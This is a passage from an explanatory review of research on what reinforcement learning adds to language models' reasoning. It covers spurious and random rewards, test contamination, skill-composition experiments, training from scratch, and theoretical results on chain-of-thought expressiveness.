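| A particular wrong answer that the original model favoured | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular: each response had a 50% chance | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

In other model families, rewards had to contain information to improve performance. OLMo2 models improved markedly only when correct answers earned the reward. Llama models improved with informative rewards, but misleading or random ones mostly left them unchanged or made them worse. Qwen2.5 models not specialized in mathematics improved with every reward except the random one.

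Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior of the Qwen mathematics models that training could strengthen. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, though it cannot run it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained such code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90%.

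Writing code more often accounts for only part of the gain. If the model wrote code in 90% of its answers, and its answers with and without code stayed as accurate as before, its score would be 0.9 × 60.9% + 0.1 × 28.0%, or about 57.6%. That is 8 points above the starting score, while random rewards added 21. Even writing code every time would raise the score only to 60.9%. Something else must have improved, perhaps the format of the answers.

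Random rewards favour no answer over another on average, so it is still puzzling that they had any effect. In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 2% can rise to 2.4% at most. A token at 90% can rise to 100%, because its upper limit of 108% is out of reach, but it cannot fall below 72%. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely therefore tend to gain, and so do habits that were already common, such as writing code. Shao and colleagues warn in the revised abstract that gains of this kind "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

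Researchers still dispute this explanation, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, sets it beside two others. The first is that Qwen was trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025, and on an uncontaminated test only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second is that any sufficiently strong model can benefit from random rewards and that the effect of GRPO's limit is too small to matter.

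*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination on the grounds that none of its reinforcement learning datasets appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This does not address the main concern, because the evidence of memorization is about the test problems, and random rewards could make a model more likely to reproduce a memorized solution.

A newer experiment suggests that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on prompts that contain no real problem, only random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The two kinds of prompt led to sharply different results in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper proposes that the instruction makes the model begin to behave as if it were solving a problem, and some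 random updates happen to strengthen this behaviour. The prompt supplied the direction and the rewards contributed no information, which is close to what context-directed extrapolation predicts.

Experiments with random rewards or a single training problem show how much of a reported gain can come from the base model, especially on an old test with an unsuitable prompt. But on AIME 2025, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Their main runs lasted 300 steps, and Wang and colleagues limited answers to 3,072 tokens. R1-Zero was trained for far longer and allowed much longer answers, and nobody has brought a base model near R1-Zero's AIME score with one training problem or a random reward.

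## Training experiments in which the starting skills are known

When a model solves a public exam problem in a way that looks new, it may have memorized the solution during pretraining. To rule this out, some researchers invent operations that the model cannot have seen before. They teach the model these operations, check that it has learned them, and then apply reinforcement learning to problems that use them.

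Most of these experiments are about composition, or combining atomic skills. If the context-directed extrapolation account is right, models should succeed less often as the combinations become less familiar.

### Combining two functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters. One removes adjacent repeats and another puts brackets around each character. They gave the functions uninformative names, such as func_16. The model has to predict the output of a function, or of several nested functions, without running any code.

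The order of the functions matters. Removing repeats from "aab" gives "ab", and adding brackets then gives «a»«b». Adding brackets first gives «a»«a»«b», where no two neighbouring characters are the same, so removing repeats changes nothing.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the code of a single function and worked out its output for a given string. The researchers kept the correct answers.
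2. They deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on about 116,000 of these answers, so that it had to learn what each function does from its name.
3. They split the functions into two sets and applied reinforcement learning to problems that used only one set. The code stayed hidden, and only a correct final string earned a reward.
4. They tested the model on combinations of functions from the other set.

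The model therefore knew every function in the test but had never practised combining those particular ones during reinforcement learning.

Training on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Its accuracy was about 90% on single functions, below 25% on two nested functions, and near zero on three or more. When the training included two-function problems, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three functions and from about 1% to 15% on four, although the model never trained on three- or four-function problems.

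Yuan and colleagues also tried supervised training on the same two-function problems. In each of several rounds, the model generated answers and then trained on the correct ones. This raised accuracy on three-function problems by less than one percentage point, so correct examples of composition were not enough. Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely and updates the model after every small batch, but the comparison does not show which of these differences mattered.

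The types of error also changed. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting, for example by applying only one function, and most of the others came from misreading it. After training on two-function problems, the model no longer ignored the nesting. It solved 28.1% of the problems, and most of its wrong answers followed the right structure but had a mistake in a single function. Gemini-2.5-Pro, another language model, sorted the errors, so the exact shares depend on how it classified them.

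On one- and two-function problems, the starting model caught up with the trained one when both had many attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' comparisons. But on five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly 1,000. Lucky guesses probably don't explain this, because an answer counts only if the whole string is right. This is much stronger evidence than the exam results that training widened the range of problems the model can solve.

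It is less clear that the ability to compose was new. The starting model already solved some two-function problems, and without those successes there would have been nothing to reward. Llama's pretraining data also included a great deal of code, where nested function calls are common. A defender of the account can say that the model extended a familiar pattern to unfamiliar functions. But a strict form of the sharpening view, in which training only makes existing solutions more frequent, does not explain why training on two-function problems made solutions to five-function problems so much easier to find.

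### Transfer to a different task

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the ability carried over to the Countdown number puzzle. They gave one model supervised training in the basic skills of both Countdown and the string tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the string tasks alone.

| Training | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|
| Basic skills in both tasks | About 17% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single string functions | About 20% |
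| The same, then reinforcement learning on one- and two-function strings | 35% |

A model with the string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely. On problems with four numbers, the best model solved about 6%, and the others scored close to zero.

This transfer is closer to the kind Bonial and colleagues ask for than the physics gains of models trained on mathematics are, because transforming strings has little in common with searching for an equation. The second row also rules out a general benefit from more reinforcement learning on strings. Yet the model may have learned something simpler than composition, such as continuing until it has completed every step. The gain was also small beyond three numbers, as the in-context-learning account would predict.

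*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of the string functions and adds branching problems, in which one function may need the results of two others. It also finds that reinforcement learning after supervised training improves results at several depths of nesting.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to Countdown and represented each solution as a tree. The expression (a + b) × (c − d) has a balanced tree, while a − (b × (c + d)) has a right-heavy one, because the complicated part comes second. The models learned to solve problems with more numbers than in training and found solutions with tree shapes they had not seen. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on right-heavy ones, even when the number of nested steps was the same. A general ability to combine skills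 should not depend so much on tree shape, but a model that writes from left to right may just find it harder to plan a part it has not yet written.

### Combining skills shown in the prompt

If reinforcement learning only replaces examples in the prompt, a model should be able to learn to combine skills from such examples. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 openly released models and nine tasks that each combine two simple skills. In one task, an asterisk before two words means replacing each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them means swapping their order. The correct answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The models already knew about opposites and word order, but they had to learn the meaning of the symbols from the prompt.

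Examples of the full combination improved the results, but examples of the separate skills usually made them worse. When the number of examples for each skill rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of Llama-13B fell by 7.5%. The models often treated the combined question as one of the simple tasks. They found the opposites but did not swap the words, and they did this more often when the prompt contained more examples about opposites.

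Adding the intermediate result to the combined examples did not remove this problem. A model would write two steps but perform the wrong operation in one of them. Liu and colleagues then labelled every step and rewrote each simple example as a combined example with a missing part. An example about opposites now had its first two steps filled in and question marks in the third. The table compares average accuracy for some of the models, with 30 examples of each skill and two of the combination:

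| Model | Plain examples | Intermediate results shown | Steps labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 70B | 71.3% | 85.9% | 88.7% |

These models can therefore compose skills from the prompt, but they easily match examples to the wrong steps. The two distilled models, which were trained on a reasoning model's solutions, still benefited from the labels.

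The failures resemble those of Yuan and colleagues' model before reinforcement learning, which also tended to perform one operation and ignore the other. In both experiments, practice or examples with combinations of skills solved the problem, but more practice or examples with the separate skills did not. This supports the idea that training partly substitutes for good examples.

The parallel does not show that prompting with examples and reinforcement learning are equivalent. Liu and colleagues' combined examples always came from the same two-step task as the question, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model went on to combine other functions and solve longer problems. A direct test would put solved two-function problems in the prompt of Yuan and colleagues' starting model and ask it to combine three or four functions. If it did as well as the trained model, reinforcement learning would have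 added little beyond what examples in the prompt can provide.

### Training that produces no new strategy

*OMEGA* (2025) reports much less composition. Its models were trained on two mathematical skills separately with reinforcement learning, then tested on problems that required both. They often scored above 69% on the separate skills but almost always failed to combine them. The training data excluded problems that needed both skills, so the result agrees with the failure of Yuan and colleagues' model after training on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for combining them, although training on combined tasks improves the separate skills too.

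*OMEGA* also reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. Some of its test problems look like the training problems but require a different kind of solution. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at applying the known method to familiar problems, but it did not lead the model to a new method, and accuracy on these test problems remained near zero in most settings.

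Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, examined how models come to use one method or another. Their problems involve arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, and each problem uses a new set of symbols for the numbers. In one example, the symbols stand for 7, followed by "add 3", "add 10" and "multiply by 4", which give 10, 9 (the remainder of 20) and 3 (the remainder of 36). An evaluation problem asks for the final result, while an inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting number.

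Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions that worked forwards from the start, solutions that worked backwards from the end, or a mixture of the two. These supervised examples had two to five steps. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps.

| Solutions in supervised training | Accuracy on short evaluation problems | Accuracy on short inversion problems | Accuracy on longer problems after reinforcement learning |
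|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | About 100% | 60–65% | About 60% overall |
| Backward only | 55–60% | About 100% | About 50% overall |
| Both | About 80% overall | About 80% overall | At least 95% on both types |

The model trained on both methods at first picked one at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion, which accounts for most of its improvement. It also made fewer mistakes when applying the chosen method. The models trained on only one method did not discover the other, and they barely improved on the type of problem their method didn't suit.

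This is close to the account's description of a model that learns which of its priors to use. But the setup may exaggerate the limit. Qwen's pretraining data surely included people solving equations by undoing the steps, but 20 passes through 2,048 examples of forward reasoning could have made the model very unlikely to use any other method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used a penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 to keep the model near its starting point, whereas R1-Zero's coefficient was 0.001 and Yuan and colleagues used no such penalty.

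Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard composition as one way of improving a known method. They found that reinforcement learning improved a method only when the problems were harder than those in supervised training. Practice at a similar difficulty did not help the model with problems outside its training range. But reinforcement learning can also fail to get started when problems are too hard. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy on problems that chain four string functions. A short stage of supervised training on compositions brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget of the direct run.

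### Separate skills as a starting point

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a case in which training on compositions before reinforcement learning was the worse preparation, so the failures do not necessarily mean that a model needs to see compositions first.

In one experiment, Qwen-2.5-1.5B was trained to answer questions about biographies of fictional people. Some questions required a fact the model had learned in training, and others required a fact stated in the prompt. The combined task required both. For example, one question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The editor's name is in the prompt, but the model has to recall who the business partner is and what that partner does.

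Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of supervised training. One covered the two skills separately, and the other used the combined task itself. They tested both models on the combined task before any reinforcement learning:

| Supervised training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
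| Combined task | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

A relation here is a link such as "spouse" or "business partner". It counts as unfamiliar if it did not appear in any training question, although the model would know the word from pretraining. After training on the combined task, the model did very well on chains of familiar relations but poorly on chains that included an unfamiliar one.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned the skills separately nearly doubled its accuracy on all three kinds of chain. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalize well. More supervised training on the same questions produced the best scores on familiar chains, but reinforcement learning produced scores more than twice as high on chains with unfamiliar relations.

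As a control, Cheng and colleagues trained two other models on 10% and 20% of the combined data, so that they started reinforcement learning with accuracy similar to that of the separate-skills model. These two gained almost nothing. What a model has already learned can therefore affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning, even among models with similar initial scores.

With repeated sampling, the model prepared with separate skills also kept its gain from reinforcement learning up to 512 attempts. For the model given supervised training on the combined task, the version from before reinforcement learning caught up by 32 attempts.

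Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new ways of combining skills when a model has mastered the individual skills. The persistent gap at 512 attempts supports this conclusion, but the separate-skills model already answered about a quarter to a third of the combined questions. Reinforcement learning or supervised training on just 50 combined examples also improved it significantly. The model must therefore have needed little further training to connect the two sources of information.

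### Problems the starting model never solves

A model that never succeeds gets no learning signal from reinforcement learning, because every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group are wrong. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues tried to start learning under these conditions. They built DELTA, a collection of programming problems that includes puzzles based on the 2010 computer game Manufactoria.

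In these puzzles, robots carry strips of coloured tape, and the player designs a factory that accepts some robots and rejects others. The factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one at the end, and send the robot along different paths. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these factories, so no model can have seen programs in it. They also wrote new puzzles, including one family in which the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

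Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the 100 test problems in this family, with 128 attempts at each. If all 12,800 attempts failed, its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers therefore changed the reward in stages:

1. At first, a program earned partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. This made the programs better, but progress stopped after about 100 steps and almost no program passed every test.
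2. The researchers then rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% did.
3. Success then rose suddenly, and the final model solved the whole test set.

They call this sudden rise grokking, a term from earlier research on small networks that memorize their training examples and only much later begin to generalize. The way GRPO works helps explain the pattern. Each step used 48 problems with 16 answers apiece, or 768 attempts. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, the average step has less than one success. But a lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87 under the usual formula, so the update strongly raises the probability of that answer. Each success makes later ones more likely, and such growth can look flat for a long time before it becomes visible.

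This is the clearest case of reinforcement learning producing solutions that the starting model could not find in a feasible number of attempts. The partial credit did not include a worked solution, so the model wasn't imitating one. It is less clear whether the strategy was new. Sun and colleagues argue that the puzzles require unusual reasoning, but they also compare solving them to building a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols and moves between states. Recognizing a sequence with such a machine is a standard computer science exercise, so the model had probably read about the basic idea, though it still had to work out how to apply it in an unfamiliar language with very few operations.

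The method did not work on a harder family, where partial credit rose a little but no program passed all the tests. Practice on easier puzzles helped only when they resembled the target. Puzzles about matching patterns of colours prepared the model for the colour-sequence family, but puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary digits did not. The account predicts this dependence on similarity, although human learners would probably show some of it too.

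### Bouncing balls and unfamiliar motion

DELTA also includes programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six kinds of simple scene, with features such as gravity or a rotating container. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. They then tested the model on harder scenes, new combinations and unfamiliar kinds of motion:

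| Test | Share of problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| New scenes at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder scenes | 50–75% |
| Medium scenes | 15–50% |
| Hard scenes | Below 10% |
| Combinations such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Special motions, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever | Near zero |

The model combined features it had practised only separately, which models in *OMEGA* and in Yuan and colleagues' experiment could not do. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can join two sections of code, while a mathematics problem may require a new idea about how the skills fit together. If so, a model needs practice at combining skills mainly when it can't already combine them. Qwen had been trained on a lot of code in which separate features work side by side.

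The last row agrees with *OMEGA*, which several of the same researchers wrote. Both sets of experiments found little progress on problems that require a different kind of solution. This suggests a limit to these training runs, which lasted 300 steps for the bouncing balls, but it doesn't show whether a longer run would find the solution. On the Manufactoria puzzles, for example, a shorter run would have missed the rise.

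### Training a model from nothing

All the experiments described so far began with a model trained on much of the internet, so it was uncertain which skills the model already had. Zhang, Neubig and Yue, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training their own models from scratch. Each had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

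A program generates each problem from a graph that records which quantities depend on which others. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. An answer counts as correct only if the final number and every intermediate step match the graph, which rules out the lucky answers that complicate pass@k on ordinary exams.

In their main experiment, the models learned problems with 2 to 10 operations in pretraining. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems from one of four ranges, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20, and tested the results on three levels of difficulty:

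| Test problems | Starting model | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | Better single answers, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11–14 operations | Sometimes succeeds within 128 attempts | Gain in pass@128 after training on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Almost never succeeds | Gain in pass@128 after training on 11–14 operations |

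The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percentage points. It depended on training on problems just beyond the pretraining range, which the model could solve occasionally. Training on easier problems mostly sharpened skills the model already had, and the model rarely earned a reward on harder ones.

On the longer problems, pass@128 has room to rise and the model has no memorized solutions, unlike on many exams. This helps explain why exams and synthetic tasks have led to different conclusions. But the longer problems used the same arithmetic operations as the shorter ones, so success on them is a gain in depth, which is consistent with the in-context-learning account.

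To test transfer between settings, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of a model's pretraining data came from a second setting. The data included problems of up to 20 operations in the first setting, but any problems in the second had only two. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every difficulty. The model failed to transfer its skill when the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the second setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

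A 1% share of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million tokens. Reinforcement learning could transfer skills learned in the first setting to the second, but only if the model already had basic experience with the second. Context-directed extrapolation predicts this requirement for atomic skills. The successful transfer is harder for the account to explain, because the model had never seen a long problem in the second setting before reinforcement learning. On the harder problems, many of its correct solutions also had structures unlike those from the first setting, so it did more than copy old solutions and change the nouns.

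Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a stage of next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations before reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, this combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as final answers raised single-attempt accuracy by another 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

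### Having the skills and finding a first solution

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes a way to reconcile these findings. Qu asks whether a model, before reinforcement learning, can carry out each atomic skill separately and whether it ever produces a complete solution in a realistic number of attempts.

If a model has the necessary skills and can combine them into a complete solution, reinforcement learning should mainly make success more frequent. If it has the skills but almost never completes a solution, it needs help combining them. If it lacks some of the skills, it needs other training before reinforcement learning. Qu treats these cases as regions on a continuous scale, because a solution that appears once in five attempts is much easier to reinforce than one that appears once in 100,000.

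Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem applies two to four operations, including both F and G. A program checks every intermediate result.

Three small models received different supervised training, followed by the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table gives their accuracy on one attempt before and after reinforcement learning:

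| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 compositions | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 compositions | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 compositions | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 compositions | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

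In the fourth row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly, but the two Qwen models learned nothing about combining them because they never produced a complete solution to reward. Gemma did learn to combine them. It had also failed every attempt at the test problems, but Qu later found that it could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes were apparently enough for learning to start.

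After 100 composed examples, the models that already knew both operations could solve some problems, while those that knew only F could not. Knowing the atomic skills thus made the composed examples more useful. However, the models in the third row used G correctly inside some compositions even though they almost always failed when asked to perform G alone. Testing a skill separately can therefore miss a model's ability to use it within a composition.

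Qu's distinction explains much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began with two-function problems that their model sometimes solved, and what it learned carried over to longer problems. The direct training in *Compositional Self-Improvement* began with four-function problems, which the model solved too rarely to learn from. Sun and colleagues overcame the same obstacle by giving their model partial credit. In the composition tests of *OMEGA*, the training contained no combined problems, so the model could not be rewarded for solving them.

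The distinction leaves some cases unexplained. Cheng and colleagues' models had similar initial accuracy but responded very differently to training, so counting complete solutions is not enough to predict the result. Their evidence suggests that knowing the separate skills also matters. Qu agrees that the experiments with F and G do not yet show how much a measure of those skills would improve the prediction. Qu also gives no rule for how rare a solution can be before reinforcement learning fails, and the explanation for Gemma came only after the result was known.

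The evidence on the in-context-learning account differs between composition and atomic skills. Reinforcement learning can help a model solve new problems by combining operations it already knows, sometimes in ways the starting model almost never did. That rules out the simplest version of sharpening but not context-directed extrapolation. No experiment here shows reinforcement learning creating an atomic skill from nothing. The models that knew only F made no progress, and the word-problem models failed in a setting they had never read about. But these models may have failed because they received no rewards, which would be a limit of the training method rather than of what a language model can learn.

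Most of the models in these experiments had between 100 million and 8 billion parameters. The tasks involved clearly separated skills, and a program could check the answers. In a real mathematics problem, a model also has to recognize which skills it needs, and there may be several ways to divide the solution into steps.

*Composition-RL* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models and ordinary problems. It joins existing problems so that the answer to one supplies a number needed in the next. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters trained on pairs and then attempted chains of three. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, up from 40.3% with reinforcement learning on the original problems, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, up from 58.5%. The models trained without pairs already solved many of these chains, so the gains suggest that training on pairs made the models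 more reliable, but not necessarily that it enabled them to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

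## What long chains of thought add

A model that combines several skills has to carry the result of one step into the next. Reasoning models write these results in a chain of thought, which becomes part of the context from which they predict the next token. If in-context learning explains how models use a user's examples, it might also explain how they use context they have written themselves.

### Inferring a task and storing a result

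Examples, such as the altered sums in Bonial and colleagues' few-shot prompt, show a model which task to perform, while the intermediate steps it writes out store what it has already computed.

Parity is a simple case. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, a model can write down the parity of the bits it has covered so far:

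| Next bit | Parity before it | Parity after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The running results are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last one is the answer. With these results, the model doesn't have to go back over the whole string, because each step needs only the latest result and the next bit. They don't help the model identify the task, which it must already have done.

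A defender of the account can point out that each step is still an ordinary prediction from context. To get from "parity 1, next bit 1" to 0, the model needs only a small pattern that its training data could easily contain. In context-directed extrapolation, the context determines which patterns the model applies, and the mechanism is the same whether a user or the model wrote that context.

In one case, writing steps and learning from the context are provably the same process. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, studied a model that reads a record of situations and rewards and has to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. A standard method starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it against the record:

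new estimate = old estimate + step size × average correction over the record

They proved that a one-layer transformer with simplified attention and suitable weights makes exactly one such correction with each step it writes. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on the length of the record, so a longer chain can extract more from the data in the context but can't make up for having too little of it.

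This only partly supports the defender, because the record in that experiment serves as a set of examples. A competition problem usually comes with no such data. Lu and colleagues also separated the effect of examples from that of prompts asking for step-by-step working.

The in-context-learning account can cover a model's reuse of results stored in its chain of thought if "in-context learning" means any use of information in the context. But carrying out a long calculation correctly would then also count as in-context learning, so the claim that models have no reasoning ability beyond it would rule out very little. The original claim relies on the narrower sense of learning from examples, and storing and reusing results goes beyond that.

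### A fixed amount of serial work per token

The models in this debate are transformers, which predict each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, but the layers run one after another. Their number therefore limits how many operations can build on each other before the next token appears, however long the problem is. The model feeds each token it writes back into the first layer, so the next prediction can build on it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe this as increasing effective depth in proportion to the length of the chain.

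Theorems about this limit use problem classes from circuit complexity, where a circuit is a network of simple logic gates. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if the number of gates grows only polynomially with input length and some gates can output the majority value of their inputs. NC¹ lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs. Researchers widely believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, and several of the theorems assume this.

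Feng and colleagues study arithmetic expressions with brackets, calculated modulo a prime number. They assume that the network's numerical precision is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Then, for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is an input length at which no such transformer can answer every expression correctly without writing out steps. With written steps, five layers of constant width are enough. The model copies the expression repeatedly, carrying out one operation each time. Modulo 11, for example, 2 × (3 + 4) becomes 2 × 7 and then 3. A similar pair of theorems covers systems of linear equations, for which four layers are enough with written steps.

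Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of steps to what a transformer can solve:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything that a finite-state machine can recognize, including parity, and possibly more |
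| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results also assume logarithmic precision. The positive results idealize the architecture in a few ways, for example by assuming that attention averages equally over the positions it selects. In their proofs, the transformer simulates one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

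Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume constant precision, which is closer to real hardware. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers directly can then solve only problems in AC⁰, which is like TC⁰ without the majority gates. Parity is provably outside AC⁰, so this limit does not rest on a conjecture. The limit remains if the transformer first takes on the order of log n steps. But with T steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, by computing one gate per step and writing down its value. The theorem allows a different transformer for each input length.

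Parity shows how much these limits depend on the assumptions. With logarithmic precision, a shallow transformer can average all the bits at once and tell from the average whether the number of ones is odd, so it doesn't need written steps. Even at constant precision, it wouldn't need them for a string of four bits. The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't establish that any particular exam problem requires a long chain.

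Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that longer chains keep adding power in principle. Let CoT(r) be the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with a number of steps proportional to r(n), where r is any reasonable function that is at least n. For every ε above zero:

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

For example, some problem can be solved with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n. The proof starts from Merrill and Sabharwal's results, which imply that raising r to the ninth power must make more problems solvable. If a small increase did not, padding the inputs with blank symbols would show that the next small increase did not either, and so on up to the ninth power, which would contradict those results.

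An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a chain of thought helps because the model can read its earlier results back. They trained small transformers to combine a sequence of reorderings of five objects. Some models learned to write each partial result and use it for the next one. Others learned to predict the same partial results but could not feed them back into the network. Only the models that wrote a chain solved the task well. The others mostly stayed around 20% accuracy, which is what guessing would give. Both groups had the partial results to learn from, so extra information about the task does not explain the difference.

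### What training can find

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a harder version of parity in which only some of the bits count and the model has to learn which ones. They proved that no gradient-based method can learn this from final answers alone in a polynomial number of updates if the gradients contain tiny worst-case errors. When the researchers also supplied the correct intermediate parities as supervision, a one-layer transformer could learn the task in a single update.

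Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not show a model any intermediate steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) examined how it can still lead a model to use them. They trained transformers on strings of 50 bits followed by either the parity alone or all the running parities. When a quarter of the training solutions included the running parities, the model learned to write them out a quarter of the time, and it got those answers right. It never learned to compute the parity in one step, so its other answers were guesses. Overall, its sampled answers were right 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5% of the time. When it always chose the most likely next token, it gave the parity alone and did no better than chance, even after millions of training sequences.

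Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100% almost at once, and the answers grew from one token to 50. A simple example explains the speed. Suppose training keeps only the correct answers and makes the model imitate them. Of 1,000 answers, 250 are long and all of these are correct, while 750 are short and half of these are correct. Long answers then make up 250 of the 625 correct ones, or 40%. Each round doubles the ratio of long to short answers, so the share of long answers rises to 57%, 73% and 84% in the next three rounds.

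The model's most likely answer can change before p, the share of long answers, reaches 50%. After the first token, the model either stops or continues. Half of the short answers begin with the same token as the long one, so continuing becomes more likely than stopping once p exceeds (1 − p)/2, or one third. A single round raises p from 25% to 40%, past this threshold.

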